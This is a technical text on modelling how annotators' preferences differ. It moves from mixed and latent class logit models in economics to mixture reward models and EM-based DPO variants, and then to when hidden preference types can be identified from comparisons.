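Much of the mixed logit's standing comes from a theorem by McFadden and Train. Suppose each member of a population maximizes a utility that is bounded and continuous in the attributes, and ties have zero probability. Then for any tolerance, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every choice set in a bounded range. The proof approximates each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes, whose coefficients vary between people and serve as the random tastes. It adds extreme-value noise on a scale small enough that it rarely changes anyone's choice.

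The theorem shows only that a good approximation exists. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it gives no practical guide to choosing $g$ or the number of polynomial terms, and that the data may not determine the parameters. They do cite simulations in which a few classes captured quite complex patterns of taste.

Without the polynomial terms, a mixed logit can fit some preferences poorly. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) examines when a model with random tastes can match any population's choices from different subsets of a fixed set of $J$ options, including all pairs and triples. In general, this requires at least $J-1$ attributes. Suppose three answers differ only in length, and some people like the medium one best while others like it least. A taste for length can only favor the longest or the shortest answer. Adding the same bonus for the medium answer to everyone's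 utility would fit one group better and the other worse. Including squared length as a second attribute solves the problem. In the paper's analysis of four DVDs with two attributes, a mixed logit without such extra terms approximates half of the 24 possible rankings poorly.

### Inferring one person's tastes

The fitted distribution describes the population, but Bayes' rule also gives a distribution for one person with choices $y$:

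$$h(a\mid y) = \frac{P(y\mid a)\,g(a\mid\theta)}{P(y\mid\theta)},$$

where $P(y\mid a)$ is the product of logits. For a latent class logit, this is the responsibility. For a mixed logit, the analyst can reuse the simulation draws and weight each by its product. In the necklace example, the annotator's expected reward gap rises from 0 to 1.46 after two short choices, and the predicted probability of a third rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

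Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, simulated how quickly estimates of a customer's tastes improve as more choices are observed. The 300 simulated customers chose repeatedly among three options, and two of their tastes varied across the population with a variance of 1. The average error in an estimated taste was 0.8 with no observed choices, 0.72 after one, about 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Revelt and Train gave the method the true population distribution. In real data on households choosing an electricity supplier, they held out each household's last choice and predicted it far more accurately when they used the household's earlier choices.

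They also suggest checking the model by averaging the individual distributions over everyone and comparing the result with the fitted $g$. For a mixture with freely fitted weights, part of this check is uninformative, because at the maximum of the likelihood each type's average responsibility equals its mixture weight even if the model is wrong.

### Fit and shape in applied studies

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose compared several models on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost.

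| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 2 | −11,378.7 |
| Same relative tastes, varying noise | 3 | −10,257.3 |
| Normal tastes | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal tastes and a separate noise term | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal tastes | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Lognormal tastes and a separate noise term | 6 | −9,323.9 |

The last four models allow tastes for time and cost to be correlated. The geometric mean probability of the route a person chose is 0.512 under the plain logit, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and 0.578 under the lognormal mixed logit. Part of the gain comes from the product inside the integral, which lets a person's earlier choices inform the prediction of later ones. Both figures measure fit to the data used to fit the models, but three extra parameters can hardly overfit 17,020 choices.

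The shape of $g$ also matters. The normal version implies that about 37% of travelers prefer a slower trip, because a normal distribution with that mean and spread extends well past zero. The lognormal version rules this out and fits better, but its long tail makes the standard deviation of the cost taste almost 15 times the mean.

A wide spread in the estimated weights of a mixed logit need not reflect taste alone. McFadden and Train fitted a mixed logit to the choices of 4,654 people, who each chose one of six vehicles. It fits significantly better than a plain logit, and the weight on vehicle size has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Taken literally, these estimates imply that 58% of people want a larger vehicle and 42% a smaller one. McFadden and Train suspect that spreads this large also reflect similarities between vehicles that the model leaves out.

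With flexible finite mixtures, researchers don't have to choose between a handful of classes and a single smooth distribution of tastes. One kind gives each class its own normal distribution, so tastes also vary within classes. Another lays a grid over possible tastes and estimates the share of people at each point. Vij and Krueger describe work by Train that fixed the grid in advance and estimated 233,280 shares in 31 minutes, but the results depended heavily on where the grid lay. Vij and Krueger's method also estimates the grid's position, using expectation-maximization. In a study of how people travel, it predicted new choices better than models with smooth distributions. Krueger and colleagues infer the number of classes from the data with a Dirichlet process.

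### Taste and noise

The logit formula fixes the size of the random term, so any difference in noise between people has to appear in their coefficients. Let $\kappa$ again be how sharply a person's choices respond to utility, and write

$$U_j = a\cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j/\kappa.$$

Multiplying the utilities by $\kappa$ changes none of the person's choices and gives $(\kappa a)\cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j$. Only the product $\kappa a$ can therefore be estimated from the choices, so a careless annotator can look like one with weak preferences. The ratios between the weights can still be estimated. An annotator with weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity might become tired and choose as if the weights were 1 and 0.5, but no change in noise could make them choose as if the weights were 1 and 2.

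Economists disagreed about how much of the variation in fitted tastes is actually variation in noise. Hess and Rose recount that Louviere and colleagues thought noise may explain a good part of it. Fiebig and colleagues proposed the generalized multinomial logit, which gives each person a random noise scale as well as random tastes, and several researchers used it to report noise and tastes separately.

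Hess and Rose argue that differences in taste and differences in noise cannot be separated when both are random and unobserved. In their Danish results, adding a separate noise term to a model with normal tastes raises the log-likelihood by 307. This large gain may not be evidence that people differ in noise, because a normal taste multiplied by a lognormal noise term has a more flexible distribution than a normal taste alone, and that flexibility could explain the better fit. With lognormal tastes, the product is still lognormal, so the noise term adds no flexibility, and the log-likelihood rises by less than 3, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

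Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that someone whose choices are noisy has small weights on everything, so differences in noise between people make all the weights rise and fall together. Ordinary tastes can also make weights correlate. People who respond to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond to cheap loans, though people who dislike borrowing may want only the rebate. If the two weights have a correlation of 0.3, that figure is the net result of all these influences, and researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributed.

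Assuming that all differences are noise can also distort the conclusions. In the Danish study, the model with the same relative tastes for everyone fits far better than the plain logit, but it lowers the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to 9. Allowing for every kind of correlation avoids this assumption but requires more parameters, and simpler models are sometimes adequate. Hess and Train cite a comparison by Keane and Wasi in which the best-fitting restrictions varied across ten datasets.

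A latent class logit can represent differences both in what annotators value and in how carefully they choose, because each class has its own full taste vector. For the same reason, careless annotators can form a separate class whose weights have the same proportions as another class's but are all close to zero. A developer who finds two preference types should check whether one reward is roughly a positive multiple of the other, apart from a constant for each prompt. If so, the types rank responses alike and may differ only in how carefully the annotators choose.

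Hess and Rose recommend using outside information, either by tying noise to measured features of the person or the task, or by adding a second kind of measurement. For annotators, the second measurement could be a set of test questions with known answers, though using them to measure carefulness assumes that all annotators are equally motivated to answer them correctly.

Taste differences are also hard to detect from one choice per person. In simulations with 1,000 single choices among three options, McFadden and Train tested whether tastes varied, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. When people differed only in their weight on one attribute, the test detected the variation 8.2% of the time. When half the people cared only about one attribute and half only about another, the detection rate rose to 39.8%.

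### From known attributes to learned rewards

Most of the probability theory also applies to reward models. The record's probability, Bayes' rule for an individual and the confounding of taste with noise have the same form when a neural network's output replaces $a\cdot x$. But the analyst chose the Danish model's two attributes in advance, whereas a reward model has to learn from text what to score and may have millions of parameters.

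This makes simulated likelihood impractical if every parameter can vary between people. Hess and Rose used 500 draws, and here each draw would be a complete reward model that had to be run on every comparison. Developers can instead fit a few complete reward functions, as in a latent class logit, or let people differ only in a short latent vector while sharing the rest of the network. The second approach has the same dimension problem as the DVD example. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of ten shared features, the model generally cannot match every population's choices among more than eleven responses to a prompt. A richer network can learn better features, but the limit remains while people differ only in those ten weights.

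Reward models are also harder to interpret than logit models. In a logit model, the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight is a price in kroner per hour, which an economist can compare with wages. The parameters of a reward network have no such units, so developers have to infer what a type of annotator prefers from the responses it scores highly.

Economists can also choose the options they show people. The vehicle survey drew its offers from 120 combinations of fuel, size and body type, and varied these features systematically. More detailed answers from language models are often longer, and comparisons between answers that differ in both detail and length cannot show which of the two an annotator likes.

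## Training a mixture of reward models by expectation-maximization

Developers can use expectation-maximization (EM) to fit a mixture of reward models when they start out knowing neither the annotators' preference types nor the reward function for each type. EM alternates between two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule to estimate each annotator's type from the current reward functions, and the second uses those estimates to refit a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each type. Economists often fit latent class logits this way, but in a mixture of reward models each class has its own neural network, or part of one, instead of a short list of taste weights.

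### Estimating the types

Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability of all of annotator $i$'s choices under type $k$'s reward. This probability is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices.

The quantity to maximize is the marginal log-likelihood, which sums over the types because nobody observes them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k P_{ik}.$$

If all annotators are of a single type, taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product over comparisons into a sum with one simple term per comparison. Having several types puts a sum over types inside the logarithm, which prevents this split, so the best reward for one type depends on how well the others already fit each annotator's comparisons.

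The E-step holds the rewards and mixture weights fixed and computes every annotator's responsibilities by Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k P_{ik}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_l P_{il}}.$$

Suppose an annotator made three choices, with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 under type 1 and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 under type 2. The products are 0.256 and 0.084. With equal mixture weights, the responsibility of type 1 is 0.256/(0.256 + 0.084) = 0.753. It was 0.842 after the first two choices, and the third lowered it because that choice is more probable under type 2.

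If type 1 makes up 20% of the population, the two products become 0.2 × 0.256 = 0.0512 and 0.8 × 0.084 = 0.0672, and the responsibility of type 1 falls to 0.432. The annotator is now more likely to be type 2, because the three choices are only about three times as likely under type 1, while type 2 is four times as common. A rule that compares only the likelihoods, 0.256 and 0.084, picks type 1 in both cases.

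### Refitting the rewards

The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and updates everything else. Each new mixture weight is the average responsibility, $w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. Each new reward maximizes a weighted version of the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_{ik}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i}\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

In the second case above, each of the annotator's three comparisons counts 0.432 toward the fit of type 1 and 0.568 toward the fit of type 2. The weights are the same for all three, including the one that fits type 2 better, because the model assigns a type to each annotator rather than to each comparison. If the types share no parameters, the M-step splits into $K$ separate reward-model fits, and existing training code only has to be changed to weight each comparison.

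### Why the likelihood never falls

The standard argument uses an identity that Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, prove for sums of positive numbers. For any probabilities $q_{i1},\dots,q_{iK}$ that add up to one,

$$\log\sum_k w_k P_{ik} \;=\; \sum_k q_{ik}\log\frac{w_k P_{ik}}{q_{ik}} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,\gamma_i).$$

The KL term is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on annotator $i$'s log-likelihood. The E-step sets $q_i$ to the responsibilities $\gamma_i$, which makes the KL term zero and the bound exact. The M-step then holds $q_i$ fixed and changes the weights and rewards to raise the bound. The new log-likelihood is at least as high as the new bound, which is at least as high as the old log-likelihood.

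For example, suppose every annotator left the record above, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the rewards stay fixed. After the E-step, the log-likelihood per annotator and the bound are both log 0.1184 = −2.13. The M-step raises the weight of type 1 from 0.2 to 0.432, which raises the bound to −2.00. The log-likelihood rises further, to −1.84, because the old responsibilities no longer match the new weights, so the KL term is positive again.

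This argument holds for any M-step update that raises the bound, even if the update doesn't reach the exact maximum. But the guarantee is only that the likelihood will not decrease, and EM can still stop at a poor solution.

### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues learn the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF with a simpler procedure:

1. Start with one pretrained reward model per type.
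2. For each annotator, compute the product $P_{ik}$ under every reward model, and assign the annotator to the type with the largest product.
3. Refit each reward model, with the ordinary unweighted loss, to the comparisons of its assigned annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a convergence criterion is met.

Hard assignment has no mixture weights and counts each annotator fully toward one type. Exact refits never lower $\sum_i \max_k \log P_{ik}$, but this objective differs from the marginal likelihood and exaggerates the differences between types when each annotator has made few choices. Suppose two equally large types choose the short necklace answer 70% and 30% of the time, and each annotator makes three such choices. Assigning people by their majority choice puts about 22% of them in the wrong type. The refit then estimates the two rates as 79% and 21%. The next assignment is the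 same, so the procedure stops. Soft responsibilities computed at the true rates would leave the estimates at 70% and 30%. With 25 choices per annotator, fewer than 2% would be assigned to the wrong type, and the two methods would nearly agree.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Each training set had 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups with different instructions. After the fourth iteration, the procedure clustered all users correctly on all three datasets. Because the groups were the same size, leaving out the mixture weights did no harm. The researchers also set the number of types to the true value of two. The method can therefore separate sharply different users under these conditions, but the experiments did not test it on small groups or people with mild preferences.

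### Policies in place of rewards

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose, uses soft responsibilities and trains one policy per type without a separate reward model. As in ordinary DPO, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy takes the place of the reward, here with a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each type. The probability of an annotator's record becomes

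$$P_{ik} = \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i}\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

A policy therefore fits an annotator's choices well if, relative to the reference policy, it has raised the probability of the chosen responses more than that of the rejected ones. The algorithm makes $K$ copies of the reference policy and sets all mixture weights to $1/K$. In each round, it computes the responsibilities from the formula above, averages them to get new mixture weights, and trains each policy with a DPO loss that weights each comparison by the policy's responsibility for its annotator. It returns the $K$ policies and the final responsibilities. When annotators pick the best of three or more responses, a softmax over the log-ratios of all the responses replaces the logistic function.

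Chidambaram and colleagues include $\beta$ in their derivation, but the printed algorithm leaves it out. This omission can change the responsibilities substantially. Suppose that, on each of three choices, type 1's log-ratio is 2 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, while type 2's log-ratios are equal. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their experiments, the responsibility of type 1 is 0.57. Without $\beta$, it is 0.85.

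The E-step also assumes that annotators of every type are equally likely to see any given prompt, so the probability of the prompts cancels from Bayes' rule. This assumption is reasonable when developers hand out prompts at random. If annotators write their own, the prompts may be evidence of type, and the formula leaves out that evidence.

### Mixtures of experts

Bohne and colleagues give each comparison its own hidden type, as MiCRo does, whereas the methods above give each person a type. They call the $K$ component policies experts. In the worked example with equal weights, the annotator's three comparisons would have responsibilities for type 1 of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.36, instead of a shared value of 0.753. The method needs no annotator identifiers, but it cannot combine evidence about a person across many choices.

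For one comparison, let $\sigma_k$ be the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice under expert $k$. Training maximizes a variational bound, which is the earlier identity without its final KL term:

$$\log\sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma_k \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k\log\sigma_k \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,w(x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is higher when the comparison is assigned to experts that predict it well. The second penalizes assignments that depart from the mixture weights. Variational methods often have to approximate $q$, but with $K$ discrete experts Bayes' rule gives it exactly, which makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood.

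The two versions of the method differ in the weights. Mix-DPO has one set of weights for all prompts and updates them by averaging responsibilities. In MoE-DPO (for mixture of experts), the weights $w_k(x)$ come from a gating network, which reads the prompt and outputs a probability for each expert. It learns to predict the responsibilities by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k q_k\log w_k(x).$$

The gating network could also take information about the user as input, so that two people with the same prompt get different mixtures.

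Developers can give each expert its own full model or put several small output layers, called heads, on one shared network. Bohne and colleagues tried both with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their first experiment used film reviews and three artificial annotation styles, which favored positive sentiment, informativeness or correct grammar. With three heads, the average responsibilities on the matching styles moved only from 0.333 to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. They interpret this as specialization, but the responsibilities hardly distinguished the styles. A single comparison often provides little evidence for one expert over another. If two equally weighted experts assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to a choice, the first expert's responsibility rises from 0.5 to just 0.545.

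The heads learned to write somewhat different reviews. One scored 0.720 on sentiment, and the others 0.616 and 0.632. The mixture scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Fixing all weights at one third gave nearly the same scores as learning them. Three separate models scored slightly higher than three heads on sentiment (0.664) and informativeness (0.350). Their grammar score is 0.465 in one of the paper's tables and 0.232 in another. The lower figure is more plausible, since the three models individually scored between 0.198 and 0.243.

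The second experiment tested the gating network on prompts for film and book reviews. MoE-DPO with two heads reached sentiment scores of 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for ordinary DPO. After pretraining, the gating network identified the source of a prompt about 65% of the time, and freezing it at that point gave scores of 0.638 and 0.709. The gain could come from extra parameters or better adaptation to each subject, but not from separating people who want opposite things, because both tasks rewarded positive reviews. Bohne, Polak and colleagues describe a test closer to annotator disagreement in their poster *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*. GPT-4 simulated four types of users, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following, and MoE-DPO achieved higher win rates with GPT-4o as the judge.

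Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO also have a problem in how they connect rewards to policies. Their policy objective gives every expert the same mixture reward, $\log\sum_k w_k(x)\exp r_k(x,y)$, and subtracts a KL penalty for each expert. If the experts have the same reference policy, as they do in the version with shared parameters, they also have the same optimal policy. In the theorem in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, the formula for the optimal policy contains the expert's own reward $r_k$, but the proof uses a corrected reward that simplifies to the shared mixture reward. The trained heads differ, so training evidently did not reach this optimum. EM-DPO avoids the problem because each policy's objective contains only the reward for its own type.

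### Starting points and saddle points

EM cannot separate types that start out identical. If all $K$ reward models are the same, each annotator's choices are equally probable under every model, so the responsibilities equal the mixture weights and every model gets the same training signal. EM-DPO's printed algorithm starts this way, with $K$ copies of one policy and equal weights. All log-ratios are initially zero, so with exact updates the policies would stay identical. Random differences in training could make them diverge, but nothing ensures that this happens quickly or in a useful direction.

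This starting point is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving the types' estimates apart would raise the likelihood. Suppose one type chooses the short answer 90% of the time, an equally large type chooses it 10% of the time, and each annotator makes three choices. If both estimated rates start at 0.5, they never move. If they start at 0.51 and 0.49, exact EM raises the first to 0.52 after one round, 0.61 after three, 0.85 after five and 0.90 after seven, while the second falls by the same amounts. A developer who stopped after two rounds might conclude that the annotators agree. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds, so their results could depend a good deal on the starting point.

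Chidambaram and colleagues therefore initialize EM-DPO with K-means, an algorithm that groups points around $K$ centers. In their K-means baseline, each user's point is the average embedding of the responses the user preferred, where an embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Computing these points is fast and requires no reward model. But if annotators judge different prompts, the embeddings also reflect the prompts' subjects, and K-means may group people by topic instead of taste. The baseline trains one DPO policy per cluster, with no EM rounds. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the baseline with two clusters came within one percentage point of EM-DPO's accuracy in every country, though EM-DPO had larger reward margins. They suggest demographic information or a language model's guesses as other starting points for future work.

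A good starting point also lowers the risk that EM stops at a local optimum, where every small change worsens the fit but a distant solution is better. With three real groups, for example, two fitted types may split the largest group between them while the third covers the other two groups. Moving one of the duplicate types to one of those two groups would improve the fit, but EM cannot get there if the intermediate steps lower the likelihood. The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood. Ten starts take about ten times as much compute, which is practical for a logit model with a few parameters but not for several large language models.

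Bohne and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to a stationary point under certain assumptions. A saddle point is also a stationary point, so the proof does not rule out merged types. One assumption is that the objective falls without limit as the parameters grow. They argue that the KL penalty ensures this, but the preference loss they minimize has no separate KL term. The assumption fails if some reward function ranks all of a type's comparisons correctly, because scaling up that reward keeps improving the fit.

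### Inexact updates and merging types

With a neural network, an exact M-step is out of reach. Developers take some gradient steps on the weighted loss and then recompute the responsibilities. If they recompute them before every step, EM becomes ordinary gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood, because

$$\nabla\log\sum_k w_kP_{ik} = \sum_k\gamma_{ik}\,\nabla\log(w_kP_{ik}).$$

Bohne and colleagues introduce the bound partly because they consider directly optimizing the marginal likelihood unstable. By this identity, though, the bound changes the gradient only if the responsibilities stay fixed for several steps. Keeping them fixed longer is closer to textbook EM, but also gives each model more time to overfit to a poor initial assignment.

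Because small batches are noisy, a step that improves the fit on one batch can lower the likelihood of the full dataset. Mix-DPO also replaces the mixture weights with the average responsibilities of the current batch, which had 64 comparisons in the experiments. A type that produces 5% of comparisons contributes 3.2 of these on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and about 4% of batches contain none, so its weight fluctuates from batch to batch. Since a type's responsibilities are proportional to its weight, a low weight after one batch also reduces its responsibilities in the next. A running average over many batches would be steadier.

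Types can also merge during training, when two reward models drift toward the same function, or one type can absorb nearly all annotators and leave the rest with almost no data. Under hard assignment, a type that loses all its annotators has nothing to train on. Bohne and colleagues propose extra terms that keep responsibilities spread out early in training and make them more decisive later. These terms act like a temperature $\alpha$ in the E-step. Applied to whole records with equal mixture weights, they would give

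$$\gamma_{ik}\propto P_{ik}^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the worked example, the responsibility of 0.753 would become 0.64 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.5$. A high temperature gives every type some data, which helps prevent one type from taking over, but it also makes the types' training signals more alike, so it does less to prevent merging. The formula for $\alpha$ in *Mix- and MoE-DPO* has the signs of its two entropy terms reversed, so the term meant to spread responsibilities would sharpen them if the formula were used as printed. The paper's experiments compare learned weights with fixed ones and trainable gating networks with frozen ones, but they do not test this schedule.

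### The cost of K models

EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and its computing time grows at least as fast, because more types may need more rounds. The E-step scores every comparison with every policy, and the M-step trains every policy on every comparison, though a developer could skip comparisons with negligible responsibility. Chidambaram and colleagues used Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on eight H100 processors, and one DPO run took about 15 minutes. With four types, five rounds and one run per type in each round, that comes to about five hours. Four such models at two bytes per parameter take up about 56 gigabytes, not counting the reference policy and the extra memory that training needs.

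Sharing a network and training only separate heads saves most of this. A reward head is especially small because it outputs a single score, whereas a policy head has to score every token in the vocabulary. If the shared network is also frozen and each reward head is linear, the M-step becomes a weighted logistic regression. Its objective is concave, so standard methods can solve it almost exactly, and the guarantee that the likelihood never falls applies in practice. Developers can compute the features once, store them and run EM from many random starts. The overall likelihood can still have several local optima. The types can also differ only in how they weight the frozen network's features. Training the shared network as well removes this restriction, but each type's updates then change the features that the other types use.

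## When the hidden types can be recovered from comparisons

Expectation-maximization always returns a set of types and weights, even if a very different set fits the comparisons equally well. Whether a single set fits best depends on how many choices each annotator makes and how many responses they choose from.

A mixture model is identifiable if no two sets of types and weights produce the same choice probabilities, apart from sets that differ only in how the types are labeled. Statisticians count those sets as the same mixture because swapping the names of two types changes nothing in the data, an ambiguity they call label switching. The definition assumes the choice probabilities are known exactly, as they would be with unlimited data.

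Other failures may affect only unusual populations. For example, if two types have the same reward, any division of their combined weight between them gives the same probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, call a model generically identifiable if the parameter values where identifiability fails have measure zero. Parameters drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set.

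### One binary comparison per annotator

Suppose each annotator has a taste vector $a$ over known features, as in the logit models from economics. If $d$ is the difference in features between responses A and B, the annotator picks A with probability $\sigma(a\cdot d)$. If half the population has taste $a$ and the other half has the opposite taste $-a$, the share who pick A is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(a\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-a\cdot d)=\tfrac12,$$

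because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. This holds for every pair of responses and every $a$. A population split over length, one split over politeness and one in which nobody cares about anything would all produce 50% on every comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this as a lemma (they write β for the taste vector), and it shows that single binary comparisons cannot identify the distribution of tastes, however many annotators take part.

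The problem is wider than evenly split populations. Write $\tau(t)=\sigma(t)-\tfrac12$. This function is odd, meaning that $\tau(-t)=-\tau(t)$. If $g(a)$ is the density of taste $a$ in the population, opposite tastes partly cancel and the share who pick A becomes

$$P(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\int \tau(a\cdot d)\,\big[g(a)-g(-a)\big]\,da.$$

Single comparisons therefore depend only on how much more common each taste is than its opposite. If 40% of a population has taste $a$, 30% has taste $-a$ and 30% is indifferent, then on a pair where people with taste $a$ pick A 80% of the time, A wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 53% of comparisons. If 15% of the population then switches from $a$ to a new taste $b$, and another 15% switches from $-a$ to $-b$, the shares with $a$ and $-a$ fall to 25% and 15%, but A still wins 53% of the time, whatever $b$ is. Even the number of types cannot be determined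 from single comparisons. The same problem arises with nonlinear rewards, because two neural networks with opposite outputs also cancel.

The formula also shows when anonymous comparisons are enough. If no two tastes in the population are exact opposites, the positive values of $g(a)-g(-a)$ already account for everyone. Nobody is left over to form pairs of opposite tastes that cancel, so the difference determines $g$, provided that the comparisons vary enough to reveal the difference in full. For example, everyone may value accuracy while half prefer brevity and half prefer detail. These two types disagree about length, but they are not opposites because both value accuracy.

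This is why the lemma is consistent with a more optimistic theorem by Zhang and colleagues. They consider two types that can give any scores to $n$ responses, and a developer who knows only the overall win rate for each pair. With at least five responses, the scores and weights are generically identifiable. Five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns (four free scores for each type and one mixture weight), while four responses give only six win rates for seven unknowns.

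Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. The proof therefore turns the win rates into polynomial equations and uses computer algebra to check one numerical example, where the only solutions are the true types and the same types with their labels swapped. An argument from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all scores. Each further response adds equations that are linear in its two scores.

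Exactly opposite types are among the measure-zero exceptions, because the first type's scores determine all of the second's. A population with two such types can have the same win rates as a different two-type population. For example, if 70% of annotators have taste $a$ and 30% have taste $-a$, every win rate is the same as if 40% had taste $a$ and 60% were indifferent.

With finite data, populations close to the exceptions are hard to recover too. Suppose 51% of annotators have taste $a$ and 49% have taste $-a$, and they judge two kinds of pairs. Annotators with taste $a$ pick A 80% of the time on the first kind and 94% on the second. The overall win rates for A are then 50.60% and 50.88%. A population in which everyone has the same very weak preference could produce 50.47% and 50.95%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection needs about a million comparisons of each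 kind to tell the two populations apart.

Label switching also makes it hard to match types across prompts. If each prompt has its own free scores, a developer might recover two types on the necklace prompt and two on a medical prompt without knowing which belong together. Unequal weights help, because the 60% type on one prompt should match the 60% type on the other. With equal weights, the developer needs either features that carry over between prompts or annotator identifiers.

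Anonymous choices are more useful when an earlier study has established what each type wants. In the necklace example, a developer who knew the two types' rates of 90% and 10% could calculate the first type's share from the overall rate of 58%: (0.58 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 60%. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study this problem for any number of types and alternatives. They write the observed choice shares as $p=M\pi$, where each column of $M$ holds one type's choice probabilities and $\pi$ holds the types' population shares. The equation has one solution for $\pi$ when the columns are linearly independent.

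Their first theorem shows that this happens for almost all choice probabilities if and only if each type can be paired with a different alternative that it sometimes chooses. There must therefore be at least as many alternatives as types. In a Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to larger choice sets, every type chooses every alternative with positive probability, so this is the only requirement. A single binary question can reveal the shares of two known types but not of three.

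### Several binary comparisons per annotator

As in the necklace example, knowing which annotator gave each answer can make it possible to detect a split that can't be detected from single comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators pick A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. If everyone answers two such questions, 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34% pick A both times, whereas 25% would if everyone were indifferent. About 60 annotators are enough to detect this difference at the error rates used above.

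Comparisons can show that annotators differ without revealing their types. Consider a second population, in which 64% of annotators pick A with probability 0.275 and 36% with probability 0.9. As in the first population, 50% pick A on one question and 34% pick A on both of two questions. The two populations' answers differ only when each annotator answers at least three questions. With three, 26.0% of the first population and 27.6% of the second pick A every time.

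In general, $K$ types require $2K-1$ answers per person if all the questions are equivalent. Let $w_k$ be the share of people who are type $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that type $k$ picks A. With $T$ answers per person, the data determine the averages $\sum_k w_k p_k^m$ for $m=1,\dots,T$. Suppose two populations of $K$ types have the same averages up to $m=2K-1$. Subtracting one population from the other leaves at most $2K$ distinct probabilities $p_j$ with coefficients $c_j$, and $\sum_j c_j p_j^m=0$ for $m=0,\dots,2K-1$, so $\sum_j c_j f(p_j)=0$ for every polynomial $f$ of degree up to $2K-1$. For each $p_j$, one such polynomial equals 1 there and 0 at all the others, so every coefficient is zero and the populations are the same.

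With one answer fewer, a nonzero solution exists. Its coefficients alternate in sign from the lowest probability to the highest, so $K$ are positive and $K$ are negative. Putting the types with positive coefficients in one population and those with negative coefficients in another gives two different sets of $K$ types that produce identical data. The 50–50 and 64–36 populations above are an example.

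Different questions can reduce the number of answers for larger $K$. Suppose everyone answers the same $2B+1$ questions on unrelated prompts. Divide these into two blocks of $B$ questions and one extra question:

1. Each block has $2^B$ possible answer patterns. Let the columns of $M_1$ and $M_2$ hold each type's pattern probabilities for the two blocks.
2. The joint frequencies of the patterns form the matrix $J = M_1WM_2^{\top}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of mixture weights.
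3. Counting only people who pick A on the extra question gives $J_A = M_1WPM_2^{\top}$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix of each type's probability of picking A.
4. If $2^B\ge K$, the columns of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are linearly independent for almost all types. Multiplying $J_A$ by the pseudoinverse of $J$ then gives a matrix whose nonzero eigenvalues are the entries of $P$ and whose eigenvectors are proportional to the columns of $M_1$.

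These eigenvectors determine the types, up to their labels, as long as no two types have the same probability on the extra question. The table compares the two designs.

| Types | Answers needed, equivalent questions | Answers that suffice, different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |

The result for different questions is generic, meaning that it holds for almost all parameter values. Kops and colleagues likewise use choices on several occasions and a theorem on tensor decompositions to recover each type's share and choice probabilities.

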